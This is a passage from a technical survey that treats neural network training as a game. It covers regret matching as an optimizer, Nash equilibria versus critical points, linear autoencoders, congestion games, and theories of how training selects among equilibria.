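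The same referee objected that the theorem excludes most activation functions used in practice. The published appendix partly answers this. It writes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which are not convex, as differences between two smooth convex functions, and assigns each function a sub-unit with the same incoming weights. The construction extends to any differentiable function if the zannis are instead rewarded for matching the activation function's true slope and offset. For convolutional networks, one protagonist controls all the weights that a layer shares between positions. Its payoff remains linear because units in the same layer do not feed one another. The theory still excludes the rectifier, which has no slope at zero, although smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

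### Regret matching as a training method

If training is a game, algorithms for finding equilibria are candidate training methods. Schuurmans and Zinkevich tried regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell had introduced in economics in 2000 and which later became a standard tool for solving poker. A player keeps a running total of its regret for not having played each action. It plays each action with a probability proportional to that total, ignoring actions whose total is negative.

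The method needs a finite list of actions, which comes from a limit on the weights. Schuurmans and Zinkevich required the absolute values of the weights into each unit to add up to at most β (an L1 constraint). The permitted region has two corners for each incoming weight, at β and −β on that weight's axis, and every permitted setting is a weighted average of the corners. Each corner is an action, and the unit's weights are the average of the corners under the current probabilities.

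Suppose that a unit has two incoming weights and β = 10. The corners (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10) have regrets of 3, −1, 1 and −2. The probabilities are then 0.75, 0, 0.25 and 0, so the weights are (7.5, 2.5). Backpropagation now gives a payoff gradient of 0.1 for the first weight and −0.2 for the second. The corners would have had payoffs of 1, −1, −2 and 2, while the weights actually used had a payoff of 0.25. Adding each corner's payoff minus 0.25 to its old regret gives new regrets of 3.75, −2.25, −1.25 and −0.25. Only the first corner still has positive regret, so the weights become (10, 0). The second weight stays at exactly zero until one of its two corners has positive regret again.

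This procedure has no step size to tune. In one-layer experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, regret matching did at least as well as two other no-regret algorithms under the same constraint, even after Schuurmans and Zinkevich tuned the step sizes of both. In deep networks, the other two algorithms were not competitive. Regret matching at first learned too quickly and left the top layers sparse, with many weights at zero. Starting the regrets at large random values fixed this but added a setting to tune.

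The first experiments with deep networks used two logical functions of eight binary inputs. Parity is true when an odd number of the inputs are true, and a network needs one hidden layer to compute it. Folded parity combines the inputs in pairs with "and", then takes the parity of the results, and a small network of threshold units needs two hidden layers to compute it. All hidden units in the experiments used a smooth approximation of the rectifier, 0.5 · log(1 + e^(2x)). Regret matching was competitive with tuned versions of gradient descent on both functions.

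On MNIST, the fully connected network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the convolutional network had three layers with 64 channels each. On both networks, regret matching reduced the training loss about as fast as a tuned RMSprop, which scales the step for each weight by the recent size of its slopes. Regret matching beat plain gradient descent and Adam, a method related to RMSprop, and had lower test error than all three. It ran 7% slower than RMSprop on the convolutional network and 85% slower on the fully connected one.

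| Task and network | Limit β | Spread of initial regrets | Weights at zero, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 | 100 | 18%, 13% |
| Folded parity | 10 | 100 | 27%, 19%, 21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30 | 50, 200, 50 | 32%, 26%, 63% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 500 | 29%, 27%, 28%, 43% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the random starting values, and the MNIST figures run from the input layer to the output layer.

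### Where the zeros come from

The comparison does not show that the game produces the sparse solutions, because it does not separate the effect of regret matching from that of the L1 constraint. Gradient descent, Adam and RMSprop ran without a constraint, and an L1 constraint is a standard way to obtain sparse weights. The referee quoted above noted that nobody had varied the size of the constraint, and called sparsity "conceptually orthogonal" to the paper's main contribution. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also do not report how many zeros the two rival algorithms produced under the same constraint.

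The constraint is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the optimizer also determines whether small weights become exactly zero. *A Bregman Learning Framework for Sparse Neural Networks* (2021) reports an image classifier trained by Adam with an L1 penalty, which is closely related to the constraint. After training, 99.7% of the weights remained nonzero. Setting the small ones to zero left about 3% of the weights, but test accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower than with unpenalized training. Regret matching doesn't need this extra step because it sets negative regrets to zero in every round. *Deep Neural Network Training with Frank-Wolfe* (2020) describes another algorithm for constrained problems. Under an L1 constraint, each step increases a single weight per layer and shrinks all the others towards zero, so something similar to the sparsity of regret matching can arise without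 a game.

The random starting regrets may matter just as much. A weight starts at zero if both of its corners have negative regret. If the starting values are independent and have a mean of zero, this happens with probability ½ · ½, so a quarter of all weights are zero before training. Outside the output layers, the MNIST networks finished with not much more than that, 26% to 32%. The output layers finished at 63% and 43%, so they clearly gained zeros during training. Both layers of the parity network finished below a quarter. Schuurmans and Zinkevich do not report the share of zeros at the start, so a quarter is only an estimate, but it suggests that much of the sparsity in the lower layers could be left over from the initialization.

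An informative test would compare regret matching with another method that produces exact zeros, training the same network under the same constraint and varying both β and the starting regrets. No such test appears to have been published, nor any later one in which regret matching sets the weights of a larger network. Later work in deep learning uses regret matching to select actions rather than to set weights. In *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), it selects a game-playing program's moves while Adam trains the network's weights, and *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses a smooth version of it.

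### Whether play reaches an equilibrium

Theorem 4 identifies the equilibria but does not show that any learning rule reaches one. Zinkevich and Schuurmans asked in 2017 whether play must approach a mixture of Nash equilibria if the protagonists have vanishing internal regret and the other players always give their best responses. Internal regret measures what a player would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played the first.

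The alternating chain from the previous section is a counterexample to the conjecture as worded. (This check is not in the paper.) The chain's output is always 0, so the antagonist always plays the line 1 − 2 · output. If the first unit moved from 0 to w while the second kept alternating between 1 and −1, the first unit's loss would alternate between 1 − 2w and 1 + 2w, which still averages 1. The second unit again has no influence, so neither unit has any internal regret. But neither of the two points the chain alternates between is critical, so by Theorem 4 neither is an equilibrium. A proof of convergence must therefore use some property of the algorithm besides its lack of regret.

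Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, give such a proof for a variant called regret matching+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round. The proof covers any smooth objective whose variables are several sets of probabilities, with one player for each set. With suitable starting regrets, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of a KKT point grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴. If the regrets start at zero, the guarantee weakens to 1/ε⁸, because small regrets allow large jumps that can overshoot. This fits the earlier observation that deep networks trained well only when the regrets started large.

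A network with smooth activation functions and an L1 constraint at each unit is a problem of this kind, because the probabilities over the corners determine the weights. The guarantee therefore covers training in principle, but only if each round uses the exact gradient over all the data. The 2016 experiments used batches of 100 images and the original version of regret matching.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in some two-player games with a shared payoff, the original version needs exponentially many rounds, relative to the number of actions, to come near a Nash equilibrium. It approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria much sooner. The delay arises because an action that did badly early on accumulates negative regret, and the player ignores it until later gains have offset the whole deficit, even if it has become the best choice in the meantime. These games are worst cases,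 and they do not show that networks have the same delay. But a connection with zero weight in such a network could be in that position, and its weight may then reflect what the connection was worth early in training, or just its random starting regrets, instead of its present value to the network.

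## What an equilibrium of a shared loss says about features

Schuurmans and Zinkevich made equilibria and critical points coincide by adding players to the game. If the units are the only players and each has the network's actual loss, an equilibrium can require more than a zero gradient. Whether we can learn anything about features from this depends on which weight settings the extra condition rules out.

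### Five kinds of solution

For a smooth loss and unrestricted weights, the solutions of a shared-loss game compare as follows.

| Solution | Changes that must not lower the loss | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | Any change by any group of players | Every other entry in this table |
| Local minimum | Any small change by any group of players | Local Nash equilibrium, critical point |
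| Nash equilibrium | Any change by one player alone | Local Nash equilibrium, critical point |
| Local Nash equilibrium | Any small change by one player alone | Critical point |
| Critical point | None (the slopes only have to be zero) | None of the others |

A local minimum need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the first unit of the two-unit chain is a rectifier, so the output is w2 · max(0, w1 · x), and the training data are an input of 1 with a target of 1 and an input of −1 with a target of 2. Near (1, 1) the rectifier is active only on the first example, and the total squared error is (w1·w2 − 1)² + 4. No small change brings this below 4, so (1, 1) is a local minimum. But changing w1 to −2 while keeping w2 at 1 lowers the loss to 1, because the network then fits the second example exactly and outputs zero on the first.

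In this small network, the equilibrium condition does restrict which features the unit can have. The jump switches the unit from responding to positive inputs to responding to negative ones, and at no equilibrium does the unit respond to positive inputs. According to Schuurmans and Zinkevich, Balduzzi inferred in a 2016 paper that local minima of a potential are Nash equilibria. The inference is sound only if no player's loss has a lower minimum elsewhere, which convexity would guarantee.

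Conversely, a Nash equilibrium need not be a local minimum, as the origin of the linear chain showed. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, give another example, in which two players share the loss

(x1 − 1)²(x2 + 1)² + (x1 + 1)²(x2 − 1)²

The three equilibria are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the loss is 0, and the origin, where it is 2. If either player stays at 0 and the other plays x, the loss is 2x² + 2, so the other's best response is also 0. Moving both to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 1.96, so the origin is a saddle. When Chao and Etesami add the term exp(−(x2 − 1)²), the three equilibria become a global minimum, a poorer local minimum and a saddle.

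The equilibrium condition adds nothing to a zero gradient if every player's loss is convex in its own action. *A Block Coordinate Descent Method for Sensor Network Localization* (2020) proves this equivalence for any number of players, and it covers linear networks with a convex loss. Chao and Etesami prove it under a different assumption, the n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which some non-convex losses also meet. For some positive number μ, every player must satisfy

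(size of the player's own gradient)² ≥ 2μ · (its loss − the lowest loss it could reach alone)

If the gradient is zero, the player has nothing left to gain, even by a large jump.

Game theorists also define a strong Nash equilibrium, from which no group of players can gain by moving together. The group can include everyone, so in a shared-loss game a strong Nash equilibrium is just a global minimum of the loss.

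### An autoencoder with two hidden units

A linear autoencoder is a network of linear units trained to reproduce its input through a narrower hidden layer. Suppose it has three uncorrelated inputs, x1, x2 and x3, with mean zero and variances 4, 2 and 1. An encoder W1 computes two hidden activities, h1 and h2, and a decoder W2 computes three outputs from them. The players are the two hidden units and the three output units, and their shared loss is the expected squared error.

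Two hidden units can carry only two independent quantities, so the best the network can do is reproduce x1 and x2 and output zero for x3. The loss is then 1, the variance of x3. Many settings of the weights achieve this:

| h1 | h2 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | (h1 + h2)/2 | (h1 − h2)/2 |
| x1 + 100·x2 | x2 | h1 − 100·h2 | h2 |

In general, we can replace W1 by G·W1 and W2 by W2·G⁻¹ for any invertible 2×2 matrix G. The two changes cancel in the product W2·W1, so the network's output stays the same. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting set of solutions, which contains one point for every invertible G, in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. Every point in the set is a global minimum and therefore a Nash equilibrium. The hidden layer encodes the same subspace at all of them, namely all combinations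 of x1 and x2, but what each unit responds to varies from point to point.

Even the similarities between hidden patterns can vary. The weights in the first row of the table map the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to the perpendicular patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights in the last row map the same inputs to (1, 0) and (100, 1), which point in almost the same direction.

The equilibrium condition alone does not fix the subspace, which takes a global minimum. Kunin and colleagues show that critical points exist for every choice of at most two principal directions. The principal directions are the uncorrelated directions of the data ranked by variance, which here are the three input axes. Since the loss is convex in each unit's weights, every critical point is also a Nash equilibrium.

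| Inputs reproduced | Loss | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | Global minimum |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | Saddle |
| x1 | 3 | Saddle |
| x2 and x3 | 4 | Saddle |
| x2 | 5 | Saddle |
| x3 | 6 | Saddle |
| None | 7 | Saddle |

At the equilibrium with h1 = x1 and h2 = x3, if the second hidden unit alone adds a little of x2 to its activity, that addition appears as an error in output 3. If output unit 2 alone changes its weights, it can add only x1 or x3, neither of which helps reproduce x2. The loss falls only if the encoder and decoder change together to replace some of x3 with x2.

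Wider hidden layers allow even more variety. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for every global minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer. Hidden units can also respond to inputs irrelevant to the task if the output weights cancel the effect of those responses. In a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a minimum at which the items' hidden-layer patterns formed the outline of an elephant.

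The same argument applies to any shared-loss game. At a global minimum, any change of weights that keeps the loss the same gives another equilibrium. The equilibrium condition depends only on comparisons of loss, so it can't be used to choose between sets of features that reach the same minimum.

### What weight decay and rectifiers remove

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, so mixtures that need large weights are no longer minima. Kunin and colleagues prove that G, which could be any invertible matrix without weight decay, must be a rotation or reflection with it. At every critical point, each hidden unit's weight from an input equals its weight to the corresponding output. With λ = 0.4, the best autoencoder in the example outputs 0.9·x1 and 0.8·x2. The equilibria are the same whether all units share the penalty or each pays only for its own weights, because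 the loss plus the total penalty is a potential in both cases.

The hidden patterns of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are now perpendicular at every global minimum, but the units can still respond to mixtures. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees makes both hidden units respond to both x1 and x2. Kunin and colleagues recover the principal directions with a singular value decomposition of the decoder, which works for any rotation. The layer's weights therefore determine the principal directions even if no unit responds to only one of them.

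Unequal penalties remove the rotation as well. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), each hidden unit has its own rate of weight decay. At every critical point, each hidden unit then responds to a single principal direction or to nothing, and at the global minima only the signs remain free. Suppose the rates in the example are 0.4 for the first hidden unit and 0.8 for the second. The total loss is 3.04 if the first unit encodes x1 and the second x2, and 3.16 if they swap. Both arrangements are equilibria. So an equilibrium of a shared loss can determine features, but here it does so because the loss itself treats the hidden units differently. (EigenGame, covered in a later section, gives the units different payoffs.)

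Rectifiers also reduce the freedom, because for most mixtures, mixing the sums before the rectifiers and undoing the mixture afterwards changes the result. If two hidden units compute sums of 1 and −1, the rectifiers output 1 and 0. Mixing the sums first, as in the second row of the table of mixtures, gives 0 and 2, which the rectifiers leave unchanged. Undoing the mixture in the next layer then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. It is always still possible to swap units within a layer, or to multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, but neither changes which features the layer contains.

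Braun and colleagues list further freedoms that do change the representation. A network can contain duplicate units that share the original's outgoing weights, or units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The weights can also take any values along input directions that never occur in the training data. This list is complete for certain networks that learn to copy another network, but may not be in general.

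In one experiment, a network with 1,024 rectifier units was trained on MNIST, and its weights were then altered until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. But the outputs themselves could change, so the altered network need not have the same loss or be an equilibrium. Changes that preserved the outputs exactly could still make the similarities between hidden patterns unrelated to the digit classes.

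Good performance on new data does not remove this freedom either. Braun and colleagues prove that in linear networks, the weights with the lowest error on a second dataset can still produce similarities between hidden representations that are unrelated to the task. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not rule these similarities out, but requiring robustness to random errors in the weights does. Game theorists use a related test when they ask which equilibria survive if players occasionally make mistakes.

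### Paths as routes in traffic

*Deep Neural Networks Are Congestion Games* (Vesseron, Redko and Laclau, 2020) treats the paths through a network as the choices in a game. Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 as a model of traffic, in which the travel time on a road depends on how many drivers use it. The paper uses the non-atomic version, which has infinitely many drivers who each have a negligible effect. In a Wardrop equilibrium, no driver can switch to a faster route, so all drivers with the same starting point have the same travel time.

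Such an equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose one road always takes an hour, while another takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers on it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

To turn a linear network into a traffic network, Vesseron and colleagues assume that its weights are not negative and that the weights leaving each unit add up to 1. Each weight is then the share of a unit's traffic that continues along that connection. Traffic of size 1 starts at every input, and the share that follows a given path is the product of the weights along it. Drivers pay only at the outputs, where each training example acts as a toll road. A driver from input i adds that input's value in the example to the road's congestion, so the total congestion equals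 the network's output for that example. For each unit of congestion they add, drivers pay the loss divided by the output, so their total cost equals the network's loss.

Consider a network with a single input of 1, two outputs and four examples, three from class 1 and one from class 2. The loss penalizes traffic to the wrong output. If a share z of the traffic goes to output 1 and the rest to output 2, the loss is 3(1 − z)² + z², and the penalties per unit of traffic on the two routes are z and 3(1 − z), respectively. These penalties are equal at z = 0.75, which also minimizes the loss.

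The agreement comes from the form of the loss, A · (output)^β, with A positive and β at least 2. Extra traffic raises this loss at β times the loss per driver. The route with the lowest loss per driver is therefore also the one where extra traffic adds least to the total. Vesseron and colleagues conclude that every local minimum of a linear network is a Wardrop equilibrium. Since all Wardrop equilibria have the same total loss, every local minimum would be a global minimum and the price of anarchy would be 1.

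Besides the restrictions on the weights, the theorem requires nonnegative inputs and hidden layers at least as wide as the output layer. The loss contains no target, so Vesseron and colleagues adapt it to classification by setting A to 0 for the correct output and to 1 for the others. The adapted loss matches the squared error only when there are two classes and each example's inputs add up to 1.

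The proof has a gap, because it considers small changes in the total traffic from each input to each output and not in the weights. These totals can be impossible to change slightly without changing some weights a lot. For a counterexample, which is not in the paper, take three inputs, three outputs and hidden units A, B and C. Unit A receives all traffic from inputs 1 and 2 and sends half to output 1 and half to output 2. Unit B carries all traffic from input 3 to output 3. Unit C carries none, and its outgoing weights lead only to output 3. The training set has four examples:

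| Inputs | Loss |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (output 2)² |
| (0, 1, 0) | (output 1)² |
| (1, 1, 3) | (output 1)² + (output 2)² |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 · (output 3)² |

The total loss is 4.5. It would be 4 if A carried only input 1 to output 1 and C carried input 2 to output 2. But sending a little traffic from input 1 or 2 through C raises the loss, because that traffic ends up at the more expensive output 3. Changing C's outgoing weights has no effect while C carries no traffic. The network is therefore at a local minimum that is neither global nor a Wardrop equilibrium. Unit A must split all its traffic in the same proportions, whereas drivers in a congestion game can each choose a whole route. (The theorem requires a positive A for every output, but adding sufficiently small penalties for the missing outputs does not remove the local minimum.)

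Braun and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Laurent and Brecht about linear networks with unrestricted weights. It shows that all local minima are global if the loss is convex and differentiable and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, so these networks do not need the congestion argument.

The extension to rectifiers has little bearing on real networks. Vesseron and colleagues assume that each path is open with the same probability, regardless of the inputs and weights, and they concede that this independence is unrealistic. Under this assumption, the expected output is the linear network's output multiplied by a constant. In the rectifier chain at the start of this section, the local minimum had a loss of 4, although a loss of 1 was attainable.

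Even where the theorem's conclusion holds, it gives no information about hidden features. Because connections inside the network have zero cost, routes through different hidden units to the same output have the same cost. In the example with four training examples, the loss is the same whether one hidden unit carries all the traffic and sends three quarters of it to output 1, or two hidden units each carry the traffic for one output.

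### Does the game only rename the gradient condition?

For linear networks, and for the game with added players, an equilibrium of the shared loss is a critical point, or its equivalent when the weights have limits. Game theory also offers regret bounds, algorithms that work unit by unit, and a way to measure how bad an equilibrium can be, which is the best reply to the objection that the game only renames the gradient condition.

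Unlike a zero gradient, regret bounds apply even if the weights never settle, although the earlier counterexample showed that they can fail for the actual loss of a rectifier network. Low regret is also compatible with a high loss. If all weights in the autoencoder are zero, no unit can reduce the loss of 7 by changing alone, so every unit has zero regret. Schuurmans and Zinkevich noted in 2016 that it was unknown whether regret-minimizing players converge to a Nash equilibrium in potential games with more than two players. The later proof by Anagnostides and colleagues covers one algorithm.

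The case for unit-by-unit algorithms is mixed, because optimization already had them in the form of block coordinate descent, which minimizes over one group of variables at a time. *Block majorization-minimization with diminishing radius for constrained nonsmooth nonconvex optimization* (2020) notes that this method can fail to reach a critical point even if the loss is convex in each group. Convergence is guaranteed with two groups, or if each group always has a unique best response. *Scalable Distance-based Multi-Agent Relative State Estimation via Block Multiconvex Optimization* (2024) uses a similar theorem, in which strong convexity in each group leads to convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Chao and Etesami show that the speed can still vary widely. Their method converges quickly on the shared loss (x1 + x2)², but much more slowly after they add a term that is extremely flat near its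 minimum.

Kunin and colleagues note that the autoencoder's encoder and decoder can each be updated exactly by solving linear equations. Suppose h1 = x1 and h2 = x3 + 0.01·x2, which is close to a saddle. In each round, the decoder and then the encoder give their best responses, and the ratio of x2 to x3 in the second code direction doubles because x2 has twice the variance. After ten rounds the ratio is about 10 to 1, and the loss approaches its minimum without any step size to tune. If h2 starts as exactly x3, the updates change nothing. The starting weights also determine which mixture of x1 and x2 each hidden unit ends up with.

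The price of anarchy is the most distinctive of the three, since a zero gradient doesn't indicate how good a critical point is. For the autoencoder it is 7, because the worst equilibrium has a loss of 7 and the best has a loss of 1. But adding 1 to the loss everywhere lowers the ratio to 4 without changing any player's incentives. With a third hidden unit, the lowest loss is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. Counting only local minima gives a ratio of 1 for the original autoencoder, so the 7 comes from saddle points that training usually escapes.

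Vesseron and colleagues propose combining this measure with regret. In games that meet a condition called smoothness, the average cost of players with vanishing regret is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. Vesseron and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a congestion game that gives such a bound for a neural network. For the autoencoder with its present players, the multiple could not be less than 7, because the players have no regret when all weights are zero. Such a bound would guarantee only that training does no worse than a network that always outputs zero.

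## How training picks one equilibrium among many

The autoencoder of the previous section has infinitely many equilibria with the same lowest loss, and its hidden units respond to different things at each of them. A training run ends at only one. In game theory, equilibrium selection is the problem of explaining which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt, the hunters' expectations of each other can determine the equilibrium, and the higher payoff from the stag gives them a reason to prefer the one where they hunt it. With a shared loss, every player's payoff is the same at all the global minima, so payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. Which minimum training reaches can depend only on the initial weights and the learning rule.

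A network with two linear hidden units shows how they do so. The first hidden unit receives an input of 1 and the second an input of 0.5, and the target is 1. The output is

β1 + 0.5 · β2

where β1 is the first unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, and β2 is the same product for the second unit. Every setting with β1 + 0.5 · β2 = 1 has zero loss and is a Nash equilibrium. If all four weights start at 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps ends near β1 = 0.995 and β2 = 0.01. If the second unit's two weights start at 0.5 instead, it ends near β1 = 0.006 and β2 = 1.99.

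The slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the other weight on the same path, the remaining error and the strength of the input. If the weights start equal, those on the stronger input grow exponentially at twice the rate of the others and remove the error before the others have grown noticeably. For the second unit to contribute as much as the first, its weights must start about twelve times as large.

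None of the theories of training below uses game theory. They describe gradient descent as a process in time, and one uses ideas from ecology. Describing them as theories of equilibrium selection is an interpretation. Balduzzi, Schuurmans and Zinkevich, and Vesseron and colleagues do use game theory, but their theorems describe the equilibria and give little indication of which one a training run will reach.

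### Dormant and active units

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the order in which units learn. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error from very small initial weights. The loss of such networks often falls in steps, staying almost constant for a long time, then dropping suddenly and levelling off again.

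Kunin and colleagues divide the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which shape the output. Let fA(x) be the combined output of the active units for input x. The residual is the part of the target they leave unexplained, r(x) = y(x) − fA(x). If a hidden unit i with weights θ contributes fi(x; θ) to the output, its utility is

Ui(θ) = average over x of fi(x; θ) · r(x)

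The weights θ include both the unit's incoming and its outgoing weights. The active units together minimize the cost

L = ½ · average over x of (y(x) − fA(x))²

The algorithm alternates between the two functions:

1. All units start dormant, so the residual is the whole target.
2. Each dormant unit adjusts the direction of its weight vector to increase its utility, while the vector's length grows at a rate that depends on that utility.
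3. The first unit whose accumulated utility reaches a threshold becomes active.
4. All active units follow the gradient of the cost until it stops falling. A unit whose weights return to near zero in this step becomes dormant again.
5. The active units' new output gives a new residual, which changes the utility of every remaining dormant unit, and the algorithm returns to step 2. It stops at a local minimum or when no dormant units remain.

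In the two-input example, with weights of total length 1, the first unit can reach a utility of at most 0.5 and the second at most 0.25. The first unit activates and raises β1 to 1. The residual is then zero, so the second unit can gain no utility and stays dormant.

The threshold depends on how the unit's output scales with its weights. For a linear or rectifier unit, it is the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial length of the weight vector. Doubling an initial length of 0.01 lowers the threshold only from 4.6 to 3.9. For a unit that squares its weighted sum, the threshold is 1 divided by the initial length, minus 1, and the same doubling lowers it from 99 to 49. Initial weights should therefore influence the order of learning much more in networks of squaring units.

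*Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which applies the framework to other algebraic tasks, describes dormant units as competing to align with informative directions. This competition is a race in which the units do not affect one another while dormant, because their outputs are too small to change the residual. The first unit to grow does change the residual, and therefore what the others gain from aligning.

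Adding a unit's output to the network lowers the shared loss by the unit's utility, Ui, minus half the average of fi². The second term is negligible when the output is tiny, so increasing a dormant unit's utility reduces the shared loss.

Whether the plateaus of the staircase are Nash equilibria depends on the choice of players. If each player controls only the weights into one unit, as in the chain, a unit with zero weights cannot lower the loss by changing only those weights. If each player is a hidden unit that controls both its incoming and outgoing weights, it can lower the loss whenever some setting of those weights gives it positive utility. The plateaus are then not equilibria, although the gradient there is still zero. With a shared loss, a different choice of players can therefore make the equilibrium condition stricter.

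For fully connected linear networks, Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training learns one direction at a time. In the autoencoder of the previous section, training would pass close to only two saddles, first the one with a loss of 7 and then the one that reproduces only x1, with a loss of 3, before reaching the minimum of 1. Kunin and colleagues had to track directions instead of units because mixing the hidden units leaves the output unchanged. The data therefore determine the order in which the directions are learned, but not which units represent them.

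Their proof that the algorithm matches gradient descent with infinitely small steps covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden unit has its own input, as in the two-input example. The proof applies in the limit of vanishing initial weights, and the general case remains open.

### Learning frequencies in order

Modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, best tests the theory. With 20 numbers, 15 + 8 gives 3. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a pattern of 20 values, and adding 1 to the number shifts the pattern by one place. The pattern is the sum of three cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier coefficients (a measure of each wave's strength) of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network has 18 hidden units, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs.

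Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant unit's utility is highest when all its weights follow cosine waves at the strongest frequency, and that the utility has no other local maxima. The highest utility grows with the cube of the frequency's coefficient, so it is eight times as large for frequency 1 as for frequency 3. Once a group of at least six units has fitted frequency 1, the utility of the remaining units has the same form as before but without that frequency, and they fit frequency 3 next. The formula for the loss predicts plateaus at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero.

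In the experiment, gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order. When run from the same initial weights, the algorithm closely reproduced how each frequency grew in the network's output. The trained units fell into groups by frequency, and the waves within each group had different phases (horizontal shifts). The proof assumes that a whole group activates at once, but the algorithm activates units one by one.

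Training does not get stuck on the plateaus. For a family of tasks that includes modular addition, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that the starting points from which training ends at a saddle have zero total volume. Training from a random start therefore has zero probability of ending at a saddle.

Kunin and colleagues point out that the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps. They suggest that a smooth curve might still consist of many small transitions.

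### A race between pathways

An earlier theory treats whole pathways as the competitors. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies deep linear networks with gates that turn parts of the network on or off for each example. The gates are specified with the data and don't depend on the weights, so the downstream switching that undermined Balduzzi's convexity argument cannot occur.

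In the paper's main example, a network must send information from any of M kinds of input to any of M kinds of output. It could build a separate pathway for each of the M² routes or use one shared hidden layer for all of them. Both solutions reach zero training error, but only the shared one works on routes missing from training.

Saxe and colleagues reduce the training of this network to two equations for each independent component of the task. If P routes share a hidden pathway, and all routes are in training, then

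τ · dB1/dt = (√P / M²) · B1 · B2 · (S − B2 · B1² · D)

τ · dB2/dt = (P / M²) · B1² · (S − B2 · B1² · D)

B1 is the strength of the component in the input and output layers, and B2 is its strength in the hidden layer. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the outputs, D is the variance of the inputs, and τ sets the time scale. With M = 10, the factor P/M² is 0.01 for a pathway that serves one route and 1 for a pathway that serves all 100, so the shared pathway learns faster and removes the error that the separate pathways would have learned from.

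In simulations, this advantage became reliable once training included about 40% of the routes. It also depended on small initial weights. With large initial weights, the network still learned the training routes, but each kind of input kept its own random representation and the network failed on the untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues found the same two effects in networks trained on rotated and permuted versions of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

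The theory does not explain how an ordinary network would acquire its gates. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) addresses this for rectifier networks on tasks where the correct answer depends on context. It shows that a shared pathway learns at least as fast as one that covers only part of the inputs or outputs. In a simulation with six possible modules, those serving two contexts learned the task, and those serving one context stayed inactive even when all six trained together. The rectifier network learned the same solution.

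### Gradient starvation

In a classification task, a feature that the network learns early can remove the error signal it would have used to learn another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, one feature appears in every training image of a class and another appears in only some. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

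*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) develops the idea for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, the slope of this loss for an example has size 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.018 when the output favors the correct class by 4. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently from one feature therefore contributes little to learning any other.

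In one experiment, a rectifier network with 500 hidden units learned to classify points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. When a small gap allowed a straight line to separate the classes, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position. Without the gap, it used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Weight decay, dropout and longer training did not make the network learn the curve when the gap was present.

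Their theorem defines starvation at the end of training. If zj is the network's response to feature j at the optimum, and si is the strength of feature i, then feature i starves feature j when

dzj / d(si²) < 0

A stronger feature i means a weaker final response to feature j. The proof covers two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, where the stronger one reduces the network's response to the weaker one. It assumes the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

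This theorem compares the minima for different datasets, not different outcomes of training on one dataset. It does not address equilibrium selection, because its loss includes weight decay, which leaves a network that is linear in its weights with only one minimum. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The linear approximation belongs to the regime in which the race described by Saxe and colleagues no longer produces shared representations, so the two theories describe different kinds of network.

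As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident. They tested it on digits whose color agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grayscale digits. The network still learned the color but used the shapes as well. All methods in this comparison had access to the test conditions for tuning. In game terms, the penalty changes the shared payoff and with it the equilibria. (A later section covers a model of shortcuts as a public-goods problem.)

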